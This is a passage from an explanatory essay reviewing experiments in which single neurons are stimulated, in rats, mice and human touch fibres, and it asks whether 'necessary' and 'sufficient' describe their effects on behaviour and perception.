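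Grace Lindsay raises a more basic doubt in an essay for The Transmitter, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*. She argues that any complex behaviour requires many conditions that are sufficient only together, and that researchers in modern neuroscience almost never know all of them. The chemical state of the circuits downstream, for example, can change what a neuron's activity does. Two laboratories with slightly different set-ups could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same neurons, even if both did their experiments well. Lindsay thinks the words "necessary" and "sufficient" encourage people to treat a behaviour as a thing with a list of requirements, when it is a process that many components produce together. She would still use stimulation and lesions to build a model of that process and to discover the conditions under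 which a result holds.

The cricket, the fly larva and the headless fly all support her objection. It should have the least force for the Mauthner cell, because that cell is close to the muscles and drives a brief, stereotyped movement. She herself notes that the early work on necessity and sufficiency dealt with circuits only a synapse or two away from simple behaviour. Even so, "necessary" and "sufficient" describe parts of the Mauthner cell's role poorly. A fish larva that has lost only the Mauthner cell body can still escape at full speed, so the cell body is not necessary for a fast escape. But the larva responds far less often than before, and a damselfly nymph may strike at a time when the larva doesn't respond.

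## Stimulating one cortical cell in rats

The neurons in the previous section mostly work in pairs or very small groups, and some connect almost directly to motor neurons. A neuron in the cerebral cortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, has far less obvious influence. It is one of millions, and most of its roughly 1,000 connections are weak, as the neuroscientist Yang Dan explains in Medical Xpress' *A Single Neuron Can Change the Activity of the Whole Brain* (2009). Even so, forcing one cortical neuron to fire in a rat sometimes moves the whiskers, and sometimes makes a trained animal respond as if it had noticed something.

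### The whisker system and the pipette

Rats explore largely by touch, using their whiskers. When something moves a whisker, signals travel through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to a region called barrel cortex, which has a separate column of cells for each large whisker. Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008), in *Behavioral detectability of single-cell stimulation in the ventral posterior medial nucleus*, give figures of about 250 neurons per whisker in the thalamus and about 10,000 in a barrel column. A different area, the whisker motor cortex, helps control whisker movement. All signals from the brain to the whisker muscles, including those from motor cortex, pass through the facial nucleus, a cluster of motor neurons in the brainstem.

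Researchers traditionally stimulate cortex by microstimulation, passing current into the tissue through an electrode. The current fires an unknown number of cells scattered over a wide area, so researchers cannot attribute an animal's reaction to any one neuron. Butovas and Schwarz (2022), in *Local Neuronal Responses to Intracortical Microstimulation in Rats' Barrel Cortex*, found that a single pulse in awake rats produced a volley of spikes and then suppressed spiking for about a tenth of a second.

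Most of the experiments below made one chosen cell fire by *juxtacellular* stimulation, which means stimulation from beside the cell. In *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, Knauer and Stüttgen (2019) lower a fine glass pipette through the cortex in steps of two thousandths of a millimetre while sending small test pulses of current through it. When the tip touches a cell, the electrical resistance rises, so each pulse produces a larger voltage. If the pulses also make the cell fire large enough spikes, the experiment can begin. They then set the current high enough to make the cell fire clearly above its usual rate during a pulse of about a fifth of a second. In 17 cells, the average rate rose from 3.1 spikes per second to 24.4 during the pulse and fell to 2.9 afterward.

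The pipette also records the cell, so the experimenter can count the spikes that the current evokes. Because the test pulses make quiet cells fire, the search finds neurons that rarely or never fire on their own, which listening for spontaneous spikes would miss. Afterwards, the experimenter can label the cell through the same pipette and find it again in the tissue.

### One cell in motor cortex, one cell next to the muscle

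In 2004, Michael Brecht and colleagues stimulated single pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, in the whisker motor cortex of rats. They used an older and more difficult technique in which the pipette breaks into the cell. A train of spikes in one pyramidal cell could evoke a long sequence of small whisker movements. For comparison, *Movement Initiation Signals in Mouse Whisker Motor Cortex* describes using light to drive excitatory cells throughout the same area in mice. The whisker swung forward on almost every trial, typically by 8.5 degrees.

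The effect depended on which layer of the cortex the cell was in. When Brecht and colleagues made a cell in layer 5 fire, the whisker movements kept a constant timing relative to the spikes, so a single cell could reset the rhythm of whisking. A cell in layer 6 could set off a burst of whisking, but the timing of the movements relative to the spikes varied.

Adding more spikes made the movement begin sooner, while changing their frequency altered its size and direction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each cell stands for one movement. The spikes also worked much better in awake rats than in anaesthetised ones, although the moment-to-moment activity of the surrounding cortex made no difference. Any description of the background conditions for this experiment would therefore have to include whether the rat was awake.

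In the facial nucleus, by contrast, researchers who stimulated 44 neurons one at a time found that half of them moved a whisker. A single spike was enough, as it is in the giant fibre of a crayfish, whereas the cortical cells needed a train of spikes. The movement began about 8 milliseconds after the spike. It was the same each time for a given neuron but differed between neurons. Most of the effective cells pushed whiskers forward, usually just one whisker and by an average of 1.8 degrees. A few pulled whiskers back, usually several together and by only 0.3 degrees.

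### An extra response on one trial in twenty

An experimenter can see a whisker move, but has to train a rat before it will report a sensation. In 2008, Arthur Houweling and Brecht taught rats to respond to low-current microstimulation of barrel cortex. They then used a pipette to make one neuron fire a short train of spikes, about 14 according to Knauer and Stüttgen, and recorded whether the rat responded. On catch trials, they stimulated nothing, to find out how often the rat responded anyway.

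The rats responded significantly more often when a single cell had fired than on catch trials. On average, the stimulation induced a response on 5% of trials. In the notation used earlier,

P(response | do(cell fires), trained rat) − P(response | no stimulation, trained rat) ≈ 0.05

If a rat responds on 20 of every 100 catch trials, it would respond on about 25 of every 100 trials with single-cell stimulation. Twenty of those 25 responses would have happened without the stimulation, so someone watching a single response could not tell whether the cell caused it. The experiment shows that spikes in one cortical cell can cause behaviour, which is remarkable given how many other cells are active. But calling the stimulation "sufficient" would overstate the result, because on average it did not come close to making the response reliable.

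The average also hides differences between cells. It would be 5% whether every cell added 5% or one cell in ten added 50% and the rest added nothing. Testing a single cell thoroughly would show how much that cell adds, but at the response rates in the example, it would take more than 500 trials of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Knauer and Stüttgen point out that researchers can run only a few trials per cell in a behaving animal and therefore calculate their statistics across cells. The pooled result can show that some cells affect the rat's behaviour, but not which ones.

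Houweling and Brecht found that the effects varied greatly. Cells that appeared to be excitatory produced only a weak bias towards responding. Cells that appeared to be inhibitory produced stronger and more variable effects, which is surprising if one expects a sensation to grow with total activity. The rats also took a long and variable time to respond. An obvious sensation would presumably have produced quick reactions, so whatever the rats detected was probably faint.

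Two checks described in the conference abstract *What do single neurons in the rat's brain contribute to movement* show that the effect depended on spikes in the chosen cell and was not a reaction to the current itself. Current too weak to make the cell fire had no effect on behaviour, and neither did twice the usual current injected outside the cells.

The abstract also reports that firing the single cell made no difference when the rat was missing the microstimulation trials just before and after it. The neuron's influence depended on what the animal was doing, as with the cricket that steers away from ultrasound only in flight. Some experimenters now try to control the animal's state. In *Place and behavioral modulation of hippocampal neurons during immobility*, a click just before each pulse makes a motionless animal more alert by the time the cell fires.

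### What was the rat reporting?

Houweling and Brecht's experiment doesn't establish that the rats felt a phantom touch on a whisker. The rats had learned to respond to microstimulation, which produces an artificial volley of spikes followed by a silence. A rat's response to the stimulation of a single cell shows at most that the cell's effects resemble those of microstimulation closely enough to trigger the same learned response. The rat may feel a touch, something unlike any touch, or no clear sensation at all. It can't report which, whereas people who receive stimulation of the visual cortex can say that they see an unfamiliar flash.

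Another possible explanation is that the stimulated cell moves a whisker and the rat feels the movement. *Optogenetic Stimulation of Cortex to Map Evoked Whisker Movements* reports that stimulating many cells in the barrel cortex of mice pulls the whisker back, perhaps because some layer 5 cells have a fairly direct route to the neurons that control whisker muscles. But a 2014 thesis from Erasmus University Rotterdam, *Behavioural effects of single-cell stimulation in Barrel cortex*, tested several types of layer 5 cell in rats, one cell at a time, and concluded that stimulating a single one is not enough to move the whiskers. This makes the explanation unlikely, though the thesis tested only layer 5.

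Including a real touch in the experiment is a better way to connect the cell with touch. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, tested whether firing one cell changed how well rats detected a whisker stimulus that they could barely feel. Firing a single cell that appeared to be inhibitory improved detection. Firing a single excitatory cell usually had no effect, but a small number of cells in the deep layers responded very strongly to the whisker stimulus, and firing one of these had an unexpectedly large effect.

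Among the excitatory cells here, the most selective ones were also the ones with a causal effect, although selectivity alone doesn't show that a cell has any effect. This finding rests on a small subset of cells, so it needs replication more than the other findings do. The experimenters also added the spikes themselves, so the finding doesn't show whether the same cells matter during normal activity. Testing that would require silencing them.

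Stimulation did not change the false alarm rate, which is how often the rats reported a touch that hadn't happened. One cell apparently helped a faint touch reach the threshold for detection but could not create the impression of a touch by itself, much like one unit in the toy case when four others are already active. In the 2008 experiment, stimulating a single cell increased responses without any touch, but those rats had learned to respond to direct stimulation of the cortex, which may have made them sensitive to weak artificial signals that other rats would ignore.

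### No effect in the thalamus

Voigt and colleagues repeated the 2008 design in the thalamus, one step earlier in the pathway. They trained rats to report microstimulation there, and all learned to detect currents of 2 to 5 microamperes. Then they stimulated single neurons near the same spot. Each 200-millisecond pulse added an average of 17.8 spikes to the 2.6 the cell would have fired anyway. The rats responded no more often than on catch trials.

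One thalamic cell is 1/250 of the cells for its whisker, while one cortical cell is 1/10,000 of the cells in its column. If a cell's influence were proportional to its share of the population, the thalamic cell should have had forty times as much influence as the cortical cell, but the experiments found the opposite pattern. Voigt and colleagues suggest that the thalamus spreads its information about touch more evenly across cells than other parts of the whisker system do. They also say that the thalamic cell may have had an effect too weak for their experiment to detect.

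The null result in the thalamus makes the positive result in cortex more believable. Some of the same researchers ran both experiments, with the same kind of pipette, training and comparison with catch trials. If the rats had been picking up a cue from the equipment, they should have responded in the thalamus experiment too. A test by an independent laboratory would be a stronger check, because Brecht or Houweling took part in all the behavioural experiments described here except those on mice.

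### Why more spikes did not help

Doron, von Heimendahl and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking Irregularity and Frequency Modulate the Behavioral Report of Single-Neuron Stimulation*, returned to barrel cortex to test which kinds of spike train rats detect best. They varied the number of spikes, their frequency and how evenly they were spaced. When excitatory cells were stimulated, rats detected lower frequencies better than higher ones and irregular trains better than regular ones, but the number of spikes made no difference. Cells that appeared to be inhibitory had a larger effect overall, and for these cells only irregularity affected detection.

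Two trains with the same number of spikes can differ in their effect because of timing alone, so no single number describes the dose in these experiments. An experimenter who finds no effect might get one by spacing the same spikes differently. The thalamic cells in Voigt and colleagues' experiment fired at about 100 spikes per second during the pulse, and high frequencies were less effective in cortex. A slower or more irregular train might have worked better, although thalamic cells may well follow different rules.

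Doron and colleagues also compared the rats with an *ideal observer*, a calculation of the best performance possible with the available evidence. The comparison suggested that the rats combined information over at least a few hundred milliseconds, which fits the slow, variable reactions that Houweling and Brecht had seen.

### How one cell's spikes spread

For the rat to respond, the stimulated cell must change the activity of other cells, and those changes must carry through to the muscles. In 2010, a group reported from recordings inside cells of rat barrel cortex that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes in other neurons. A single cell therefore has more influence than its weak connections suggest, but its stimulation is also harder to detect, because the cortex amplifies stray spikes just as much as the experimenter's. The researchers concluded that the cortex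 must be full of noise.

The extra activity reaches some types of cell more than others. The modelling study *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* describes an experiment by Kwan and Dan, who stimulated single cells in the visual cortex of mice and watched neighbouring cells under a microscope, using a signal that brightens when a cell is active. Only 20 of 1,152 other pyramidal cells responded (under 2%), compared with 5 of 17 inhibitory cells of a class that contains the protein somatostatin. Seventeen is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

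If one excitatory cell mainly activates inhibitory cells, firing it could reduce activity in the cells around it. Knauer and Stüttgen found a hint of this in barrel cortex. They fired 17 single cells in two anaesthetised rats while recording from 630 nearby units (sets of spikes that probably came from one cell each). Fifty units changed their firing rate significantly, 20 upwards and 30 downwards. About 31 would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance, so most of the 50 are probably false positives. Still, 50 is more than chance would easily produce, and the average rate across all 630 units fell slightly, by 0.05 spikes per second. Knauer and Stüttgen present these as preliminary results from a feasibility study, and two rats are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

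The wiring may also explain why inhibitory cells had stronger effects on behaviour. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* (Bernardi, Doron and colleagues, 2021) describes a computer model built from anatomical measurements. In the model, an excitatory cell connects to about 15% of the other excitatory cells nearby, while a fast-spiking inhibitory cell connects to between 40% and 50% of them. With 2,000 excitatory cells in the neighbourhood, one excitatory cell connects to roughly 300 of them and one inhibitory cell to roughly 800 to 1,000.

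### Switching the state of the cortex

In 2009, Dan's own laboratory reported a much larger effect, which it had found by accident. Her team was studying how the brain's overall state affects the strengthening of connections between neurons. In anaesthetised rats, they used one electrode to make a single cortical neuron fire rapidly, a second to activate nearby connections, and a third to record the combined activity of the area. They needed the brain's state to stay constant, but it kept changing when they stimulated the single cell.

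Repeated high-frequency bursts in one neuron could switch the cortex between two patterns of activity, in either direction. One pattern resembles deep sleep, with the activity of many neurons rising and falling together in large slow waves. The other is faster and less synchronised, and resembles the sleep in which people dream most vividly. Electrodes several millimetres away detected the switch.

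Dan, who led the work, told Medical Xpress that her team had to make the cell fire repeatedly and very fast, which neurons don't normally do, so they may have been imitating the effect of many cells firing at once. She considered it an open question whether one neuron could do this under normal conditions. She didn't know how the effect worked, though she suspected a loop through the thalamus. An anaesthetised brain may also be close to the boundary between the two patterns, so that a small stimulus is enough to switch it from one to the other. The same stimulus might do nothing in a fully awake animal.

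If firing one cell can change the overall state of the cortex, a rat in the detection experiments might have noticed and responded to that change, which carries no information about a particular whisker. This is unlikely because the trains in those experiments were much gentler than repeated bursts, but the 2008 result alone does not rule it out. The 2018 result is harder to explain this way, because the excitatory cells that improved detection were specifically the ones that responded strongly to the whisker.

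### A model that detects one cell in 2,600

Bernardi and Lindner (2017), in *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation in large random networks of integrate-and-fire neurons*, simulated a network to test whether a brain area that receives signals from barrel cortex could detect the stimulation of one cell against so much noise. They looked for the stimulation in the activity of a subset of the network's cells, and matched the rats' detection rates when the subset was slightly biased towards particular neurons. They treat the bias as a stand-in for training, since a rat that has practised detecting stimulation at one spot may have learned to give more weight to the relevant cells.

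That model accounted for the size of the effect but could not explain the results on spike timing, which Bernardi and colleagues tried to explain with their 2021 model. It simulates 2,000 excitatory neurons and 600 inhibitory neurons of two types, about the number of cells within a fifth of a millimetre of the stimulated cell. In the model, many cells fire more slowly as they keep firing, and many synapses weaken with use. The connections from excitatory cells to somatostatin cells, however, fail about half the time at low firing rates and become more reliable with repeated use, which would help to explain why Kwan and Dan saw somatostatin cells respond so readily.

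The team then stimulated one excitatory cell at random and compared ways of detecting it. An *integrator* adds up the recent activity A(t) of a sample of cells, counting inhibitory ones as negative, and registers a detection if the total crosses a threshold at any point in a 600-millisecond window. A *differentiator* looks for change instead. It takes the activity now and subtracts the activity a short time ΔT earlier:

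D(t) = A(t) − A(t − ΔT)

Suppose that, without noise, steady stimulation raises A from 0 to 2 and holds it there. The integrator's total then stays at 2 until the stimulation ends. With noise added, the total has more chances to cross the threshold during a longer stimulus, so detection should improve with duration. D rises to 2 at the start, but returns to 0 after ΔT and stays there until the stimulation ends, so a longer stimulus adds almost nothing. An irregular stimulus raises and lowers A repeatedly, and each rise gives D another chance to cross the threshold. The rats' responses fit the pattern expected from D, since they did not depend on how long the stimulation lasted but became much more frequent when it was irregular.

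In the simulations, the integrator failed to reproduce the behavioural results, even with the adapting cells and weakening synapses. The differentiator reproduced the main ones, including the weak dependence on stimulus strength. Real neurons would need some way to do the subtraction, so Bernardi and colleagues built a second network of 12,000 cells that approximates it. Signals from barrel cortex excite the output cells directly, and about 10 milliseconds later the same signals arrive again through inhibitory cells and cancel most of the excitation, so only changes get through.

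*Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* proposes instead that excitation has to spread quickly, before inhibition can stop it. This happens in its model network because cells with many outgoing connections have relatively few incoming ones. Both explanations include delayed inhibition, but recording the cells downstream of barrel cortex during single-cell stimulation could help decide between them.

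The 2021 model also succeeds partly because Bernardi and colleagues made some choices to fit the experimental results. They set the integrator to react to a fall in activity and the differentiator to react to a rise, and they say they did so because this combination gives an effect in the same direction as the experiments. They also left the cancellation in the second network incomplete because that improved the match. Their comparison covers only the stimulation of excitatory cells, but the strongest effects in rats came from stimulating inhibitory ones.

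## How many cortical cells a mouse needs before it notices

Laser methods can activate exactly ten chosen cells in a mouse, which neither a glass pipette nor an ordinary electrode can do. Researchers have used these methods to find out how many cells they must activate before a mouse responds reliably, and whether activating cells that respond most strongly to a particular sight makes the mouse behave as if it had seen that sight.

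### Aiming light at chosen cells

The method is called two-photon optogenetics. Researchers usually inject a virus carrying the genes for two proteins. One is light-sensitive, as in the fly experiments, and the other glows more brightly when the cell is active. A microscope can then film hundreds of cells while the experimenter stimulates a few of them.

Two-photon stimulation uses an infrared laser that affects the light-sensitive protein only where two photons arrive almost together, which rarely happens outside the laser's focus. An ordinary lamp would activate every light-sensitive cell in its path. To reach many cells at once, a liquid-crystal device shapes the beam into a hologram with a bright spot on each target. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application* explains that each spot traces a spiral over its cell. The targeting is accurate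 but not perfect. In *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex*, a targeted cell's response fell rapidly as the experimenters moved the spot 10, 20 and 30 thousandths of a millimetre to one side.

### From 200 cells down to 5

In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) used this method in barrel cortex, the whisker area. They stimulated only excitatory cells in layer 2/3, near the surface.

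Mice don't notice a few stimulated cells without practice, so the team first lit up the whole area with an LED, a much stronger stimulus. Half a second later, they gave the mouse a sugary drink, whether or not it had licked. The mice soon learned to lick when the light came on. From then on, they had to lick to get the drink, and over several days the team dimmed the LED to a small fraction of its original power. Finally, the team used the laser to stimulate 200 chosen cells instead. Twelve mice licked on 88% of these trials, compared with 11% of catch trials.

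For the main test, the team divided the 200 cells into groups of 100, 75, 50, 25, 10 and 5, and mixed the group sizes at random. Typically, fewer than half of the targeted cells responded to the laser. Because the team filmed the cells through the microscope, it could plot the mice's behaviour against the number of cells that actually became active.

The response rate rose with the number of active cells along an S-shaped curve, from the catch-trial rate to a ceiling. It had risen 10% of the way with about 14 active cells, 50% with about 22 and 90% with about 37. The team calls the 10% point the perceptual threshold. It varied considerably between sessions, and the estimates come from only six mice. Even so, 14 cells is a tiny fraction of the area's roughly 400,000 neurons. An earlier study that used ordinary light put the threshold at about 60 cells, but it had to estimate the number afterwards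 from slices of tissue.

The threshold also fell with practice. Across two successive sessions with small groups of cells, the response rate rose from 17% to 28%. Mice tested on different cells in the second session improved about as much as mice tested on the same ones. This is hard to reconcile with Bernardi and Lindner's model of detection in rats, in which the area that reads out barrel cortex gives extra weight to particular cells. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest that training may instead raise the weight of most cells in the trained area.

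When stimulation activated more target cells, it also suppressed more of their neighbours, but the number of neighbours that became more active did not clearly increase. As a result, the ratio of activated to suppressed cells across the whole population stayed close to its level on catch trials.

Licking itself changes activity in barrel cortex, and calcium imaging is too slow to show whether a cell's activity caused a lick or resulted from it. The team therefore compared group sizes using equal numbers of trials with and without a response. After this correction, the number of active target cells still predicted the mice's behaviour well, while the activity of neighbouring cells predicted almost nothing. The mice were apparently responding to the stimulated cells themselves rather than to excitation spreading from them. However, the team imaged only the upper layers of the cortex, so excitation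 could have spread undetected in deeper layers.

### What the curve implies for a single cell

The cells' effects reinforce one another, much like those of the ten units in the toy case. If each cell had a small, independent chance of triggering a lick, and 14 cells together raised the probability of licking 10% of the way to its ceiling, 37 cells would raise it about 24% of the way. In the mice, 37 cells raised it 90% of the way.

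Near the middle of the curve, each additional active cell raised the probability of a lick by about five percentage points, which happens to match the average effect of a single cell in Houweling and Brecht's rats. But in the mice, a cell had this much influence only when about twenty others were also firing. Extrapolating the pooled curve to one cell gives an added lick probability of less than one in a million.

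The one-in-a-million figure depends entirely on the shape of the curve the team chose to fit, so it does not establish a contradiction with the rat result. The team never stimulated one cell alone. Their smallest group had five targets, of which perhaps two or three would have become active. They ran about 29 trials of each group size per session over 11 sessions, or roughly 320 trials per size. With a catch-trial response rate of about 11%, and assuming a similar number of catch trials, a rise of five percentage points would be only about twice its standard error. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in rats. Such an effect would also fall below the threshold, because the threshold is defined as the 10% point.

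The difference in cell type is more interesting. The rat experiments included inhibitory cells, which had the strongest effects, and many excitatory cells in layer 5, which sends much of the cortex's output to other parts of the brain. Dalgleish and colleagues stimulated only excitatory cells in layer 2/3. If a few influential cells account for most of the average effect in rats, a random sample of those layer 2/3 cells might contain hardly any influential ones.

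The number of spikes explains much less, because the laser evoked about 10 spikes in each mouse cell and the current evoked about 14 in each rat cell. There is no obvious difference in training either, since both groups of animals first learned to detect the activation of many cells at once. The species and the details of the stimulation do differ.

The two findings are probably compatible. Some single cells can slightly change how often a trained animal responds, and reliable detection through layer 2/3 takes a few dozen cells. Stimulating individual cells from both layers in the same mice would test this, but would take many trials.

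### Activating cells that prefer a particular pattern

Dalgleish and colleagues chose cells that were sensitive to the laser, regardless of what those cells normally respond to. A mouse that licks may therefore have noticed only that something happened. To reproduce a concept's effect, the stimulation would have to convey something more specific than that.

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is a good place to try this because many of its cells respond most strongly to edges or stripes at a particular angle, and experimenters can measure each cell's preferred angle before stimulating it. In mice, cells with different preferences lie mixed together, as *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* notes, so an electrode would activate all kinds at once. A hologram can target cells that share a preference. In the same study, experimenters trained a computer program,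 called a decoder, to identify the angle of real stripes from activity in the visual cortex. The decoder could also classify the activity produced by stimulating similarly tuned cells while the mouse was shown nothing. This confirms that the artificial activity carries information about angle, but it doesn't show that a mouse would use that information.

*Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (Marshel et al., 2019) tested whether mice use it. The researchers trained mice to tell visual patterns apart, then used holograms to activate chosen groups of cells. This stimulation could make the mice give the response they had learned for an orientation. The activity that followed resembled the brain's normal response to the visual stimulus and predicted what the mouse would do. Smaller groups in layer 5 worked as well as larger groups in layer 2/3, which supports the explanation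 above for the difference between mice and rats.

According to Dalgleish and colleagues, practice with one set of cells in that experiment seems to have helped only with other cells that had compatible tuning. In barrel cortex, practice helped with other cells in general. This difference is a good sign that the mice in the visual task had learned to respond to a particular kind of activity and that adding more spikes would not have been enough, though it doesn't establish that they saw stripes.

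### Two cells standing in for a whole group

In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (2019), Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues tried to get the same kind of result with only two cells. Their mice learned to lick when stripes drifted in one direction (the "Go" pattern) and to hold back when stripes drifted at right angles to it. In trained mice, the Go pattern reliably activated a group of about 14 of the recorded cells.

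The team then looked for cells that might activate the rest of the group, which is called pattern completion. They fitted a statistical model to the recordings and chose cells whose activity predicted the Go pattern well and had strong statistical links to the activity of other cells. These links are only correlations, so the team had to stimulate the chosen cells to test whether they could activate the others.

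When the Go pattern was faint, stimulating two of these cells along with it raised the mice's performance from 58% to 83%. Performance is the percentage of Go trials with a lick minus the percentage of other trials with a lick. The stimulation also roughly doubled the number of active cells in the group on successful trials. Stimulating other members of the group did not recruit more cells. All of these cells were selective for the Go pattern, but only some could trigger the activity that normally accompanies it.

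In one test, the mouse saw only a grey screen while the team stimulated the two cells. The whole Go group became active on about 5% of trials. Performance on those trials was 71%, compared with 18% when only part of the group became active. The mouse licked after about the same delay as it did when it saw the real pattern.

The difference between 71% and 18% may not be caused by the group's response, because the experimenters controlled when to stimulate but not when the whole group responded. When a mouse is more alert, its cells may be easier to activate and it may also be more likely to lick, which would produce the same difference even if the group had no influence on licking. Comparing all stimulated trials with unstimulated trials avoids this problem. If partial activation had no effect, the rare trials in which the whole group responded would have raised overall performance by less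 than three percentage points. So activating the two cells is far from sufficient when the screen is blank, though it helps considerably when the screen shows a faint pattern.

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues conclude that these groups can be "necessary and sufficient" for the behaviour. As evidence for necessity, they report that stimulating unrelated cells while the Go pattern was on the screen made the Go group respond far less reliably and lowered performance from 82% to 67%. But this stimulation interfered with the circuit without removing the group. The mice also still performed fairly well even though the group almost never responded as a whole, which if anything counts against necessity.

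The team also tried stimulating one cell instead of two, but this never recalled the Go group, according to unpublished data mentioned in the paper. In an earlier experiment, *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles* (Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues, 2016), the same laboratory created an artificial group by repeatedly activating a set of cells together until they began to fire as a group on their own. Stimulating a single cell could then set off the group, but the experiment measured activity in the cortex, not behaviour. Even two cells is unusually few. *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior*, a 2022 review, contrasts this approach with studies that activated 10 to 30 cells at once.

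### One cell can weaken the response to its own preferred pattern

Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, found that stimulating one cell suppressed, on average, other cells with the same preference. If it had recruited them instead, the stimulation would have produced a faint version of the normal response to the cell's preferred pattern.

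One experiment used a laser to stimulate single excitatory cells in layer 2/3 of V1 while awake mice watched faint drifting stripes. The laser added about six spikes in a quarter of a second, which kept the cell's activity within its natural range. Control trials aimed the laser at spots with no light-sensitive cell. Stimulating a cell made other cells slightly less active on average, and the reduction was greater in cells with similar tuning. When the stripes matched the stimulated cell's preference, the rest of the population responded to them about 2% less strongly, and a decoder identified their angle about 2% less accurately.

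The effect on any one neighbour was far too small to measure reliably. Chettih and Harvey repeated the stimulation 150 to 200 times per pair of cells and estimate that they would have needed about 2,500 repeats for the signal to equal the noise. The averages are more trustworthy because they pool many thousands of pairs. Unlike the average pair, cells whose activity rose and fell together very closely tended to excite each other. The pattern-completion cells of Carrillo-Reid and colleagues may belong to such pairs, in which case the two studies would not conflict.

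Group size also seems to matter. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* reports that activating similarly tuned cells in V1 can have opposite effects on the rest of the network, depending on how many cells the experimenters activate. The effect of activating one cell therefore does not reliably predict even the direction of the effect of activating thirty.

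When a mouse sees vertical stripes, many cells that prefer vertical become active together. Artificially activating one of them can make the others slightly less active, so the resulting pattern is not just a weaker version of the natural one. This is a problem for any claim that activating one cell is equivalent to seeing the stripes.

### Alert mice and faint stripes

Russell, Fişek and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state*, show how much the effect of stimulating cells can depend on how engaged the mouse is. They trained 12 mice to lick when a small patch of stripes appeared, at contrasts from 1% to 100%. On some trials, they also stimulated about 20 V1 cells that preferred those stripes. They split each session's trials into a more engaged half and a less engaged half, using a wide pupil and little synchrony between cells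 in the moments before each trial as signs of engagement.

| State of the mouse | Faint stripes (2% contrast) | Clearer stripes (10% contrast) |
|---|---|---|
| more engaged | stimulation improved detection | stimulation impaired detection |
| less engaged | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |

The "less engaged" mice still performed the task well. Russell and colleagues also tested the difference between the two states directly and found it statistically significant. The direct test matters because an effect can easily be significant in one half of the data and not in the other by chance.

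The result in the bottom row may reflect another pathway to the response, since animals can perform some visual tasks with the cortex silenced or removed. The result in the top row is harder to reconcile with the idea that these cells simply represent the stripes. Raising the contrast of real stripes makes them easier to detect, so if activating the cells were equivalent to raising the contrast, it should never have made detection worse.

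As contrast increased, the stimulation suppressed neighbouring cells with similar tuning more strongly. This suppression grew in step with the change in behaviour and probably explains it. The result fits an older idea about V1, summarised in *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, that connections within the area amplify weak signals to help detection and suppress strong ones to help the animal tell patterns apart. Twenty extra active cells might then add to a weak response but cause enough inhibition to reduce a strong one.

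The background may also explain a recent result that seems to contradict the suppression Chettih and Harvey found. In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) stimulated single excitatory cells in V1, one at a time, and report that even a few added spikes could recruit a large fraction of the local network. The response grew much more slowly than the stimulation, so the first few spikes had a disproportionate effect. These mice were resting with nothing to look at, whereas those in the 2019 experiment were watching stripes. Other differences, such as the depth of the recorded cells or how the two teams measured a response, could also matter. Separating these explanations would require experiments that change one factor at a time.

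Ribeiro and colleagues could work out the site of stimulation from the activity of the surrounding cells, despite large variation from trial to trial. But neither their mice nor Chettih and Harvey's had a task, so neither experiment can show whether a mouse would notice the stimulation of a single cell, let alone respond as if it had seen the cell's preferred pattern.

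## Single touch fibres, concept cells and electrodes in humans and monkeys

Unlike rats and mice, people can describe what they experience. Since the early 1980s, physiologists have stimulated single touch fibres in volunteers' hands and asked what they felt. Volunteers often report a touch at a definite spot on the skin, and different types of fibre give different sensations. Of the experiments described so far, these come closest to showing that activating one neuron can reproduce the content of an experience as well as a response to it.

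### Four types of touch fibre

About 17,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the hairless skin of a human hand, as Johansson and Vallbo report in *Tactile sensory coding in the glabrous skin of the human hand* (1983). Fast-adapting (FA) fibres fire only while the skin is moving, while slowly adapting (SA) fibres keep firing for as long as something presses on it. Each group contains type I fibres, which respond to a small patch of skin with sharp borders, and type II fibres, which respond to a wide area with vague borders.

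To stimulate one fibre, an experimenter pushes a fine tungsten electrode through the skin into a nerve, then prods the hand until the electrode picks up spikes from a single fibre. The experimenter identifies the fibre's type and its receptive field, the patch of skin where touch excites it. The experimenter then sends a train of very weak current pulses through the same electrode, and the volunteer reports what they feel and where on the hand they feel it.

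*Microstimulation of single tactile afferents from the human hand* (Vallbo, Olsson and colleagues, 1984) used this method to relate sensations to fibre types. The table combines its results with those of other laboratories. *Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans* (Watkins, Amante and colleagues, 2022) reviews most of those other results.

| Fibre type | What normally excites it | What people report when current excites it |
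|---|---|---|
| FA-I | movement of a small patch of skin | vibration, flutter or tingling at a small spot |
| FA-II | rapid vibration, even some distance away | vibration over a larger area |
| SA-I | steady pressure on a small patch, especially from an edge | pressure or pulling at a small spot |
| SA-II | stretching of the skin and steady pressure | nothing consistent in early studies; broad, gentle pressure in 2022 |

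Johansson and Vallbo compare the SA-I sensation to a soft watercolour brush held steadily against the skin. Another group found the same contrast when it stimulated fibres during brain scans. *Mapping quantal touch using 7 Tesla functional magnetic resonance imaging* describes 33 fibres from four people. FA-I fibres typically produced vibration or buzzing, and SA-I fibres pressure or pulling.

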